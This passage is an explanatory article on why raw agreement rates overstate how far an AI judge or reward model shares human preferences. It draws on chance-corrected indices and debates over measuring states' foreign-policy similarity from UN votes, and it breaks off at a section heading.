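# Why raw agreement rates mislead as a measure of whether an AI shares human preferences

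## What does an agreement rate measure, and why is it used to judge AI?

An agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. A judge can be a person, an AI model or a government. An item is anything they both judge, such as a pair of chatbot replies, a survey question or a draft United Nations resolution. If two judges answer 100 items and match on 83, their agreement rate is 83 percent. The calculation does not adjust for matches that occur by chance or for how easy the items were.

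AI developers use agreement rates because human judgment is slow and expensive to collect, and a model that reproduces it can replace it. Many developers also read a high rate as evidence that the model shares human preferences. Political scientists have long made similar inferences about governments from their votes at the United Nations, and they have argued for decades about what the percentage leaves out.

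When there are only two possible answers, the agreement rate can be calculated from a table with four cells. For *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade other models' work against checklists, and compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three human experts. The experts passed 65.8 percent of the checklist criteria and failed 34.2 percent. The AI grader passed 2.4 percent that the experts had failed and failed 1.4 percent that they had passed. These figures determine the other two cells, where the grader and the experts agreed.

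| Percent of criteria | Experts: pass | Experts: fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader: pass | 64.4 | 2.4 |
| AI grader: fail | 1.4 | 31.8 |

The agreement rate is the sum of the two cells in which the verdicts match: 64.4 + 31.8 = 96.2 percent. The sum doesn't show how the matches divide between passes and fails. A grader that passed every criterion without opening a file would also have an agreement rate of 96.2 percent on work where the experts passed 96.2 percent of the criteria.

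Some comparisons allow a tie. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations, human experts and an automated grader compared a model's work with a human professional's. They scored each comparison 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on an item was 1 − |H − A|, where H is the human expert's score and A is the automated grader's. Identical answers count as 1, opposite preferences as 0, and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5.

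### Three uses in AI

One use of the agreement rate is to check an LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. The use of LLM judges has spread fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used one, of which 7 dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The studies commonly checked the judge against human experts using the agreement rate, correlation, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches by chance. LLM judges are attractive because expert comparisons are slow, taking over an hour each on average in *GDPval*. The automated grader there agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time.

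This kind of agreement can be evidence of different things. The criteria in *MKA* concern computed values, tolerances and required fields, so its 96.2 percent agreement rate mostly shows that the grader can check a spreadsheet or slide deck correctly. The experts in *GDPval* also weighed style, format and relevance, so matching their judgments requires something closer to shared taste.

Developers also use agreement to test a reward model, which learns from human choices to score outputs and whose scores then train another model. This measure is usually called "pairwise accuracy". *RMGAP* (2026) defines it as the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred reply above the rejected one, so the human choice counts as the right answer. In *DualEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, one proprietary reward model matched the human winner in 87.5 percent of mathematics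 pairs, 73.9 percent of coding pairs and 71.5 percent of miscellaneous pairs. A public reward model did worse in each domain, and the paper concludes that the proprietary one is "substantially more human-aligned". The comparison left out every pair that people had judged a tie.

These scores matter because a reward model's errors can pass into the models it is used to train. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a widely used test of reward models, describes accuracy on such a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for good training, because the result also depends on the training setup.

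In the third use, the model answers for itself rather than standing in for a person. An evaluator asks it a question from an opinion survey, or has it choose between two courses of action, and compares its answer with people's answers. These questions often have no correct answer, so a match looks like direct evidence of a shared attitude. But people answer them differently, so the evaluator has to decide whose answer the model should match. It may be one respondent's answer or a pooled label, which is a single answer the evaluator derives from many people's, usually by taking the majority or median.

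### Preferences and choices

Evaluators observe choices and want to know about preferences. A choice is a judge's response to one item, while a preference is a disposition that covers many possible choices, including ones nobody has yet offered.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind reward models, gives an example from a collection of human feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second reply. That choice is equally consistent with a preference for true answers, long answers or cautious answers. A model that also picked the second reply would agree with the person on this item, whichever of these preferences led to its choice.

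The survey treats the observed choice as depending on the difference between two hidden scores, one for each reply. On this account, two judges with fixed preferences can agree at almost any rate, depending on which pairs of replies they compare. Suppose a person's score gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity, while a model's score gives brevity twice the weight of accuracy. When one reply is both more accurate and shorter, both judges pick it. When one reply is more accurate by one unit and the other is shorter by one unit, the person's scores differ by 2 − 1 = 1 in favor of the accurate reply, and the model's differ by the same amount in favor of the short one, so they always disagree. With the same preferences throughout, the judges agree on 90 percent of a pool with 90 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, 50 percent of an even mixture, and none of a pool containing only the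 second kind.

Real agreement rates vary in the same way. In *GDPval*, both the experts' agreement with one another and the automated grader's agreement with the experts were highest on work from the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to that work being easier to tell from a professional's. Singh and colleagues used the same measure in *MKA*, where experts agreed with one another 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent in *GDPval*. Some of the gap may come from the experts being different people, but whether a cell holds the right number leaves far less to dispute than which of two reports is better. Singh and colleagues had also filtered the pool, keeping only the more heavily weighted criteria and trimming redundant passes. They warn that their 96.2 percent figure may not carry over exactly to minor formatting checks.

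Tests of reward models differ just as widely. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, the top reward models exceeded 95 percent on the original RewardBench, while the best score was 70.1 percent on RM-Bench and 64.3 percent on JudgeBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains that JudgeBench puts more weight on factual and logical correctness than on taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that scores fall by around 20 points on average from the first RewardBench to the second, and describes the second test's items as harder and more realistic. But *Diffusion Reward Models* notes that the second test mostly asks for the best of four replies, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time instead of half. That change alone may account for some of the 20 points.

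### Votes in the General Assembly

All 193 member states of the United Nations sit in its General Assembly, and each has one vote. At the start of each annual session, the plenary and six main committees receive their agenda items, and states then draft resolutions under them. These resolutions are recommendations without legal force. A draft normally needs a simple majority to pass, but matters such as peace and security, the budget and the admission of members require two thirds.

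The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* guide assumes that every draft resolution will pass without a vote unless somebody asks for one. Roughly 80 percent of resolutions pass this way, according to the UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Such a consensus is weaker than unanimity, because it means only that no state objected strongly enough to force a vote. The UN's *Action Phase* guide notes that a government with reservations may still join because the great majority wants the text or because it would rather not take a public side. If there is a vote, a show of hands records only the totals, while a roll-call vote, also known as a recorded vote, records each state's yes, no or abstention.

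Many studies use those records. Nobody can observe a state's preferences directly, as Gallop and Minhas point out in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, so scholars infer them from behavior, chiefly from UN votes or alliances. A major reason the votes are popular, according to Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* (2022), is that they cover a long period and essentially every country. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) contains 916,554 entries from 1946 to September 2025, each of them one state's vote on one resolution, but it covers only resolutions that passed. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) describes Assembly votes as the standard source for measures of states' foreign policy preferences. It estimates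 each state's ideal point, a position on a scale of underlying preference, whereas most earlier papers compared the votes of pairs of states.

Lijphart (1963) made early use of such comparisons in *The Analysis of Bloc Voting in the General Assembly*. To find out which states voted as blocs without deciding the blocs' membership beforehand, Lijphart computed an index of agreement for pairs of states over 44 roll calls on colonial questions from the 1956, 1957 and 1958 sessions. The index treated an abstention as a position between yes and no, an assumption Lijphart called "somewhat tenuous" because states abstain for many reasons. Lijphart added in a footnote that the United States and the Soviet Union had often both voted no on a proposal for entirely different reasons, and did not think this could realistically count as full agreement.

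Later work kept the same basic calculation. *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) describes how the economists Alesina and Dollar, studying who receives foreign aid, used the proportion of votes that a country had in common with the United States or Japan as a sign of friendship. Signorino and Ritter's S score, which became the standard index of foreign policy similarity, is based on the proportion of disagreement. All such measures rest on the premise that votes are "revealed preferences", as Häge and Hug put it.

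The premise does not always hold. *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, by Heraty and Kilby, reviews evidence that the United States has bought votes with aid and that small states stay away from votes to avoid offending a great power. Delegates also make mistakes. On Christmas Eve 2024, the Assembly held 38 roll calls in two and a quarter hours. In one of them, the United States voted for a paragraph about the effects of nuclear war and afterwards told the Secretariat that it had meant to vote against it.

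Set beside an AI evaluation, the Assembly's records have the same form:

| General Assembly | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| State | Judge (a person or a model) |
| Resolution | Item |
| Yes, abstention, no | One reply, tie, the other reply |
| Agenda | Item pool |

The formulas are also alike. Häge and Hug count a yes against a no as a greater disagreement than a yes against an abstention, and *GDPval* follows the same principle by giving half credit for ties. No published study appears to have applied the UN measures to the preferences of AI models, so the case for applying the UN lessons to AI rests on this shared form. It doesn't require models to resemble governments, and they clearly differ in some ways. For instance, states write and negotiate the resolutions they vote on, whereas a model has no say in its test items.

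Three things can change an agreement rate while everyone's preferences stay the same. The first is lopsided base rates. If two judges both give the same answer most of the time, they will often agree even if their answers are unrelated. The second is consensus items, which nearly everyone answers alike. These raise the agreement rate even for judges who differ on every contested question. The third is the selection of items, which determines which disagreements can appear.

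## How do lopsided base rates create agreement?

Suppose two moderators each independently flag a random 5 percent of a chatbot's replies as harmful. They both pass the same 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the replies and both flag the same 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. They therefore agree on 90.5 percent of the replies, even though neither considered what the replies said.

In general, suppose one judge says yes to a share p of the items and the other to a share q. If their answers are independent, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When the two base rates are equal, it rises like this:

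| Each judge's base rate for the commoner answer | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98% |

Expected agreement also equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), so it is above half when both judges lean toward the same answer and below half when they lean toward opposite answers. It is exactly half if either judge splits the answers evenly, however strongly the other leans.

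Chance-corrected indices compare the disagreement between two judges with the disagreement that independent answers would produce:

index = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The index is 1 if the judges never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as independent judges would, and negative if they disagree more often than that. The S score, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa all fit this form, as *Choice or Circumstance?* (Häge, 2011) showed for measures of foreign policy similarity. All three use the same observed disagreement and differ only in the base rates they assume when calculating the expected disagreement.

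| Index | Assumed base rates | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| S | Both judges give each answer half the time | 1/2 |
| Scott's pi | Both judges share one base rate, m = (p + q)/2 | 2m(1 − m) |
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge has a separate base rate, p or q | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) |

S uses an expected disagreement of one half, so it equals 1 minus twice the observed disagreement and contains the same information as the agreement rate. Pi adjusts for answers that are common to both judges. Kappa also adjusts for a difference between the judges, which makes its expected disagreement larger than pi's by (p − q)²/2. So pi is never higher than S or kappa, while kappa can be higher or lower than S.

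The grader from the previous section passed every criterion without opening a file. The experts failed 3.8 percent of the criteria, so the grader disagreed with them 3.8 percent of the time. The expected disagreement is also 3.8 percent, because a judge who always says yes is expected to disagree as often as the other judge says no. Since the observed and expected disagreement are equal, kappa is 0, even though the agreement rate is 96.2 percent.

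For graded answers, such as yes, abstain and no, the formulas use the distances between answers instead of counting mismatches. Häge squares the distances, so a yes against an abstention counts a quarter as much as a yes against a no. Under S, the expected distance is half the largest possible one. Pi bases it on the spread of both judges' answers around their common mean. Kappa uses each judge's spread around that judge's own mean and adds the squared gap between the two means.

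### The dispute over foreign policy similarity

Scott published pi in 1955 and Cohen published kappa in 1960, but scholars of international relations took a different approach. In 1975 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing two states' alliances to judge how similar their foreign policies were. Each country in the world is an item, and a state's answer is the strength of its tie to that country: 0 for no alliance, 1 for an entente, 2 for a neutrality or nonaggression pact, and 3 for a defense pact.

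Bueno de Mesquita compared the answers with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. To compute it, a researcher takes every pair of countries and checks whether the two states have the stronger tie to the same one. The researcher then subtracts the number of pairs the states rank in opposite orders from the number they rank in the same order, and divides the result by a total that allows for tied ranks.

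Signorino and Ritter objected in 1999 that tau-b shows only whether two states rank their partners alike, not whether they have the same kinds of ties. Suppose one state's ties to three countries are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 1, 2 and 3. Tau-b is 1, the maximum, although the two states don't have the same type of tie with any of the three countries. Signorino and Ritter's S adds up the distances between the ties, which come to 3 out of a possible 9 here, and gives 1 − 2 × 3/9 = 0.33.

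An LLM judge that rates every answer one point below a doctor's rating would have a perfect correlation with the doctor but an agreement rate of zero. Li and colleagues warn that medical evaluations need to distinguish correlation, which measures whether the judge preserves the experts' ordering, from agreement, which measures whether it assigns the same labels.

S soon replaced tau-b. Bennett and Rupert (2003) compared the two across a wide range of places and years in *Comparing measures of political similarity*. According to Häge, they and other critics found problems with S but offered no workable alternative.

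Signorino and Ritter illustrate the problem in one of their own examples, which compares the alliance ties of Germany and Russia with 20 European states in 1914, the year the two went to war. The blog post *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* reproduces the data and the results, a tau-b of 0.03 and an S of 0.40, which indicates moderate similarity. For 13 of the 20 states, including Norway, Portugal and Albania, Germany and Russia "match" because neither had an alliance there.

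Chance correction removes most of that similarity. If the data record only whether a tie exists, each power has ties with 4 of the 20 states, including itself, because by convention every state counts as its own ally. Italy is the only tie they share. They disagree on 6 states, or 30 percent, so S is again 0.40. Two powers that each had ties with 20 percent of the states, formed independently of each other, would be expected to disagree on 32 percent of the list, so pi and kappa are both 1 − 0.30/0.32 = 0.06.

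Signorino and Ritter knew that absent alliances were a problem and suggested giving more weight to ties with powerful states. This changes the German–Russian score from 0.40 to −0.46, which fits the outbreak of war much better. Häge objects that power is so concentrated that weighting discards most of the data. In 1985 the five largest powers would have contributed more than half of every score. A stranger consequence, described in the blog post, is that the similarity of Israel and Jordan in 1950 would depend much more on their ties with India than with Egypt. Häge also argues that deciding which countries matter is a question of sampling, and that researchers who want weights can apply them to pi or kappa too.

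Häge's case for those two indices starts from three imaginary pairs of states, X and Y. The observed disagreement is always 0.40.

| | Balanced | Both rarely ally | Opposite tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X allies with | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Y allies with | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Both ally | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Neither allies | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Only one allies | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected disagreement: S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
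| Expected disagreement: pi | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement: kappa | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| **S** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| **Pi** | **0.20** | **−0.25** | **0.20** |
| **Kappa** | **0.20** | **−0.25** | **0.31** |

When both states ally with half the world, S, pi and kappa are equal. In the second case, each state allies with only 20 percent of countries and they have no ally in common. They disagree on 40 percent of countries, which is the most possible with so few alliances. Yet S is still 0.20, while pi and kappa fall to −0.25.

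In the last pair, X is allied with 30 percent of countries and Y with 70 percent, so they have to disagree on at least 40 percent. They disagree on exactly that many, because every ally of X is also an ally of Y. Kappa rises to 0.31 because it accounts for the difference in base rates. Pi stays at 0.20 because it uses the average of the two base rates, which is 50 percent.

Real alliances produce the same distortion. Häge computed Britain's similarity to the other permanent members of the UN Security Council from 1950 to 1990. Measured by S, Britain was about as close to the Soviet Union as to the United States, and considerably closer to China than to the United States throughout. With pi or kappa, Britain's scores with France and the United States stay positive and fairly large, while those with China and the Soviet Union are negative for most of the period.

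An invented example shows how S can go so wrong. Suppose that, of 100 countries, Britain allies with 15, the United States with the same 15 and 25 more, and China with 2 others. Britain and the United States disagree on 25 countries, and Britain and China on 17, so S is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.66 for the second. All 83 matches between Britain and China are countries with which neither has an alliance. The expected disagreement under kappa is 0.43 for Britain and the United States but only 0.164 for Britain and China, so kappa is 0.42 for the allies and −0.04 for the adversaries.

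Häge's evidence is that the corrected scores look right to anyone who knows the history, which Häge admits is "an especially shaky standard". None of the indices is mathematically mistaken, but the arithmetic explains why S fails in this case, and it will fail the same way wherever one answer is much more common than the other.

Signorino and Ritter might still reply that kappa has the same flaw they saw in tau-b, since it depends on whether the two states' ties vary together. Häge accepts that it does, but argues that if two states' choices don't tend to vary together, a researcher has no grounds for attributing them to a shared preference.

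### Pi or kappa?

The choice between pi and kappa depends on why two judges have different base rates. The United States has many more allies than Luxembourg largely because it can defend distant countries and Luxembourg can't. That difference is weak evidence of which countries either one supports, so Häge recommends kappa for alliances, because kappa adjusts for it. In the General Assembly, voting yes, voting no and abstaining are equally easy. If one state votes no far more often than another, it probably objects to more of the resolutions. Häge therefore prefers pi for UN votes, because pi counts the difference as disagreement.

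The blog post ranks kappa above pi, but it is about alliances, so it doesn't contradict this. Lee (2024) continued the wider argument in *Concept and measurement*, which reexamined S and tau-b and proposed new indicators. These give values similar to the old ones, but Lee considers them easier to interpret.

An AI model's answers resemble votes in this respect, since a model can say no as easily as yes. If a model rejects more requests than people do, or approves more essays, that may be the difference in preference the evaluator wants to detect. By Häge's reasoning, pi would then be the better index, although AI evaluations usually report kappa. In practice the two rarely differ by much. When the base rates are 10 points apart, the expected disagreement under pi differs from that under kappa by only half a percentage point.

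The choice between S and either corrected index matters more, as Häge showed with both UN votes and alliances. In both, S scores cluster toward the top of the scale, as if nearly all governments had more interests in common than in conflict. Pi and kappa scores center on zero.

Häge then repeated an analysis from Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). Gartzke had argued that economic development, open capital markets and compatible interests, rather than democracy itself, explain why democracies rarely fight each other. One of Gartzke's statistical models predicted the start of wars but left out foreign policy similarity, on the grounds that it made no significant difference. Häge put it back in, using similarity scores from UN votes for about 158,000 observations of pairs of states:

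| Similarity measure added | Its coefficient (standard error) | Coefficient for the more democratic state's score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.008 (0.051) |
| S | 3.595 (1.177) | 0.080 (0.026) |
| Pi | 1.193 (1.003) | 0.026 (0.040) |
| Kappa | −0.078 (1.076) | −0.009 (0.040) |

With S in the model, states that vote alike appear significantly more likely to go to war, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Democracy also becomes significant, which contradicts Gartzke's main claim. With pi or kappa, neither effect is significant. This doesn't prove that pi and kappa are right, because a researcher can't choose a measure just because it supports a theory. But it shows that an uncorrected measure of agreement can change conclusions about other things, such as the role of democracy.

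### Reading kappa in AI evaluations

AI evaluations often report kappa, but a low kappa beside a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that base rates were lopsided. For example, in *DischargeSim*, a study of hospital discharge conversations by Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), a nurse and a physician compared the explanations that two AI systems gave a simulated patient in each of 49 cases. The two clinicians agreed 85.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.715), and an LLM judge agreed with the clinicians 79.6 percent of the time (kappa 0.591).

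Li and colleagues cite the second result in their review of medical LLM judges, rounded to 0.80 and 0.59. They present it as an example of how much lower the corrected figure can be "when one rating category dominates". The original numbers don't support that explanation. Rearranging the formula gives the expected agreement:

expected agreement = (agreement rate − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Expected agreement is 50.1 percent between the LLM judge and the clinicians, and 49.8 percent between the two clinicians. It can be this close to half only if at least one judge in each comparison chose the two answers almost equally often. If both had favored the same answer 80 percent of the time, expected agreement would have been 68 percent, and an agreement rate of 79.6 percent would have meant a kappa of only 0.36.

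The drop from 0.80 to 0.59 is therefore a change of scale. An agreement rate runs from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5 when answers are balanced, while kappa puts chance at 0. Yao and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.593 for the LLM judge, which is practically the same as the kappa. The percentage, the kappa and the correlation are therefore a single piece of evidence here. That evidence is fairly weak, because on 49 cases the gap between 79.6 and 85.7 percent is three cases.

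*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail about its legal benchmark to calculate kappa directly. The benchmark tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with official replies from the country's fire agency. To check the marking, the researchers compared it with human verdicts on a set of GPT-4o's own answers.

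| Percent of answers | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| LLM judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The LLM judge and the humans agreed that 61.2 percent of the answers were correct and 27.1 percent were incorrect, so the agreement rate is 88.3 percent. The judge marked 62.1 percent of the answers correct and the humans marked 72.0 percent correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 55.3 percent. Observed disagreement is 11.7 percent and expected disagreement is 44.7 percent, which gives a kappa of 1 − 0.117/0.447 = 0.74.

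Lopsided base rates account for little of the difference between 88.3 percent and 0.74. S, which assumes balanced answers, is already 0.77, and allowing for the actual base rates lowers the figure by only another 0.03. Calculating kappa is still useful because it lets us compare the LLM judge with human raters. Chae and colleagues report that two of them, rating the answers independently, reached a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the judge. Readers could easily compare the 0.88 with the judge's 88.3 percent instead, which would make the judge look as reliable as a person.

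Neither index shows that the disagreements ran almost entirely one way. The LLM judge rejected 10.8 percent of answers that people accepted, and accepted only 0.9 percent that people rejected. Chae and colleagues found that it often penalized answers for giving more detail than the official reply. Pi is supposed to count a difference in strictness as disagreement, but it also comes to 0.74, so an evaluator has to look at the four cells to see the imbalance.

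Chance correction can also confirm that a high agreement rate is well founded. In the benchmark of professional tasks from the previous section, the AI grader passed 66.8 percent of the criteria and the experts passed 65.8 percent, so their expected agreement by chance was also 55.3 percent. They actually agreed 96.2 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.91, so very little of that result comes from the base rates.

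### Why random order makes kappa redundant

Base rates are less straightforward when judges choose between two replies. Evaluators usually record the choice as "first" or "second", which, unlike "correct" or "harmful", don't describe the same quality from one item to the next. Many evaluators also randomize the order for each pair because LLM judges can favor whichever reply comes first.

A judge who chooses by content will then pick the first reply about half the time. If at least one of the two judges does so, the expected agreement is one half, and so is the expected disagreement. Writing A for the agreement rate:

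kappa = 1 − (1 − A)/(1/2) = 2A − 1

This is the same as S. Apart from small chance imbalances in the order, an agreement rate of 75 percent gives a kappa of 0.50, and 90 percent gives 0.80. If the pairs in the reward model test described earlier were in random order, the proprietary model's scores of 87.5, 73.9 and 71.5 percent would become kappas of 0.75, 0.48 and 0.43. Kappa would rank any two models the same way as the percentages and add no information.

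Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the two answers, even if the choices stay the same. Datasets for training reward models often label the reply the person preferred "chosen" and the other "rejected". If an evaluator computed kappa from those labels, the person's answer would always be "chosen". Expected agreement would then equal the model's agreement rate, so kappa would be 0 for every reward model, good or bad.

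Kappa depends on how answers are labeled, and an evaluator can use this to test for a shared shallow cue. Suppose a person and a model each pick the longer reply 80 percent of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of pairs. If the evaluator records their answers as "first" and "second", with the replies in random order, kappa is 0.36, which looks like modest but real agreement about quality. If the evaluator records the same answers as "longer" and "shorter", both base rates are 80 percent, the agreement expected by chance is 68 percent, and kappa is 0.

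Randomizing the order can't remove this kind of agreement, because a reply's length doesn't depend on its position. Li and colleagues list a preference for longer replies among the known biases of LLM judges and recommend controlling for length as well as order. An evaluator who can't control for length can still calculate kappa with "longer" and "shorter" as the labels. The same method works for any cue the evaluator can identify in each pair, such as which reply contains a list or which model wrote each reply.

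Item difficulty is harder to correct for. Suppose a person and a model always agree on easy pairs, where one reply is plainly better, and choose independently on difficult ones, so kappa on the difficult pairs is 0. If 60 percent of the pairs are easy, they agree on 60 + 20 = 80 percent of the pool, and kappa is 0.60. If 90 percent are easy, they agree on 95 percent, and kappa is 0.90. The base rates don't reveal this difference in difficulty, because each judge picks the first reply half the time in both pools.

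## How do items that everyone answers alike change the score?

The pools of easy and difficult pairs at the end of the previous section follow a general rule. Let c be the share of consensus items in a pool. The remaining share, 1 − c, consists of contested items, on which people divide. Two judges' agreement rate is then a weighted average:

total agreement = c × (agreement on consensus items) + (1 − c) × (agreement on contested items)

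If both judges give the usual answer on every consensus item, their score is c + (1 − c) × (agreement on contested items), where c is the share of items that are consensus items. The score can't fall below c, even if the judges disagree on every contested item. If two models both give the usual answer on every consensus item, the gap between their scores is only 1 − c times the gap on contested items.

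Suppose one model matches a person on 80 percent of the contested items and another on 50 percent:

| Consensus share of the pool | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 75% | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

If the items have two possible answers, the second model does no better than chance on the ones that people answer differently, even though both models seem to share the person's preferences almost completely in the last row.

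If a judge gives the consensus answer on every item that everyone answers alike, its agreement on the contested items is (total − c)/(1 − c), where c is the consensus items' share of the pool. A total score of 95 percent then means 90 percent agreement on contested items if c is one half, 75 percent if c is four fifths, and 50 percent if c is nine tenths.

Consensus items also make a test seem more informative than it is. If two models pass all 900 consensus items in a pool of 1,000, they can differ only on the other 100, so the comparison is no more precise than one using those 100 items alone.

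### Two ways to count agreement with the United States

The US State Department has reported to Congress since 1984 on how often each UN member votes with the United States, a rate it calls "voting coincidence". The main figure covers only resolutions that went to a vote. Since 1993 the department has also published a figure that counts resolutions adopted by consensus as agreement.

Nepal's 2005 record in the US State Department's *Country Voting Practices in the United Nations* shows how much unanimous decisions can raise an agreement rate. Nepal and the United States voted the same way 12 times and opposite ways 66 times. The department ignored abstentions in those years, so the agreement rate was 12/78 = 15.4 percent. The General Assembly also adopted 183 resolutions by consensus. The department credited each country with a share of these based on its attendance at recorded votes, or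 about 181 for Nepal. Counting them as agreements raises the rate to (12 + 181)/(78 + 181) = 74.5 percent.

By 2024 the department had changed its method and gave half a point for an absence or for an abstention by only one of the two countries. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*, the Assembly adopted 342 resolutions that year, 95 by vote and 247 (72 percent) by consensus. Average coincidence with the United States was 46 percent on the votes, so the formula gives 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.46 = 85 percent, which matches the department's combined figure.

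| Coincidence with the United States, 2024 | Votes only | Votes and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 89% | 97% |
| United Kingdom | 77% | 94% |
| Germany | 72% | 92% |
| Average of all members | 46% | 85% |
| China | 32% | 81% |
| Russia | 28% | 80% |
| Iran | 26% | 80% |
| Nicaragua | 21% | 78% |

Israel had the highest coincidence and Nicaragua the lowest. Their scores differed by 68 points on votes alone, but by only 19 points with consensus included. By the combined measure, the United States and Iran agreed 80 percent of the time, which many AI evaluators would consider a good result for a model and a person.

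A country that never votes can still get a high agreement score. Venezuela couldn't vote in 2024 because it owed the UN money. It got half a point for each absence, which gave it a coincidence score of 51 percent. Counting it as agreeing with every consensus resolution raised the score to 86 percent, just above the world average. The department notes that the true alignment of such countries is unknown.

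The combined figure can also move in the opposite direction from the votes. The US State Department's *Report to the Congress on Voting Practices at the United Nations* for 2005 shows that average coincidence on votes rose from 23.3 to 25.0 percent between 2004 and 2005, while the figure including consensus fell from 81.3 to 77.6 percent. This was probably because the share of resolutions adopted by consensus fell from 76 to 71 percent. Including consensus also makes the decline since 1995 look much smaller. From 1995 to 2005, coincidence on votes halved from 50.6 to 25.0 percent, while the combined figure fell only from 88.2 to 77.6 percent.

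If consensus items made up the same share of every country's total, adding them would shrink the gaps between countries but keep the ranking. In practice the share varies. The US State Department's *General Assembly—Overall Votes* puts agreement with the United States in 2005 at 18.2 percent for Cambodia and 8.5 percent for Pakistan when only votes count. With consensus resolutions included, Pakistan is slightly ahead, by 73.7 percent to 73.4. Pakistan abstained 15 times, and the department ignored abstentions, so Pakistan had fewer votes in its total. Cambodia never abstained but missed 13 votes, so the department credited it with fewer consensus resolutions. Consensus resolutions make up about 71 percent of Pakistan's total and 67 percent of Cambodia's, enough of a difference to reverse their order.

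The same reversal can occur in AI evaluations if models skip different items or if each model is tested on a different sample of conversations. A model whose sample contains more easy comparisons can score higher than one that agrees with people more often on the difficult ones.

### The case for counting consensus

The State Department defends both figures. It considers recorded votes a better guide to who supports or opposes the United States, but accepts that leaving out consensus "understates areas of general agreement". Most scholars who measure similarity use only the recorded votes. Häge and Hug think this is a mistake and built a small artificial example to show why.

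In the example, the Assembly adopts ten resolutions a year for two years, and the United States and the Soviet Union each cast the same votes in both years. Each year, they both support four resolutions, both abstain on one, and differ on the other five. The distance between a yes and a no is 2, and the distance between an abstention and either one is 1. Each year their distances add up to 8 out of a possible 20, so their disagreement is 0.40.

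Only the other states change. In the first year they all support two of the four resolutions that both powers support, and in the second year they support all four. Suppose a scholar now drops the consensus resolutions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions adopted by consensus | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement on all ten resolutions | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Disagreement without consensus resolutions | 8/16 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

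Other countries began to support resolutions that both powers already supported, and that alone makes the two powers seem to have drifted apart. Kappa doesn't prevent this. It is 0.05 on the full list, but without the consensus resolutions it falls to −0.07 in the first year and −0.33 in the second.

Häge and Hug argue that the similarity of two states should depend on how those two states vote. If both support a resolution, their support is equally good evidence of agreement whether or not China objects. The distortion could be large in real data because the share of resolutions that went to a recorded vote ranged from about 10 percent to nearly 50 percent between 1945 and 2011. A researcher cannot remove it by subtracting a constant for each year, because adding two consensus resolutions to eight votes lowers a disagreement of 0.50 to 0.40 but lowers one of 0.25 only to 0.20.

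But counting resolutions adopted by consensus creates a similar problem. If the Assembly had also adopted 20 routine resolutions by consensus in the second year, the two powers' disagreement would have fallen from 0.40 to 8/60 = 0.13, again without any change in their views. A score based only on votes depends on what other states choose to contest, while a combined score depends on how many uncontroversial resolutions are drafted. People who evaluate AI face the same choice. Removing every pair on which the human raters were unanimous can lower a model's agreement with one of those raters, and adding obvious pairs can raise it, even though the model and the rater judge as they did before.

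### Is consensus real agreement?

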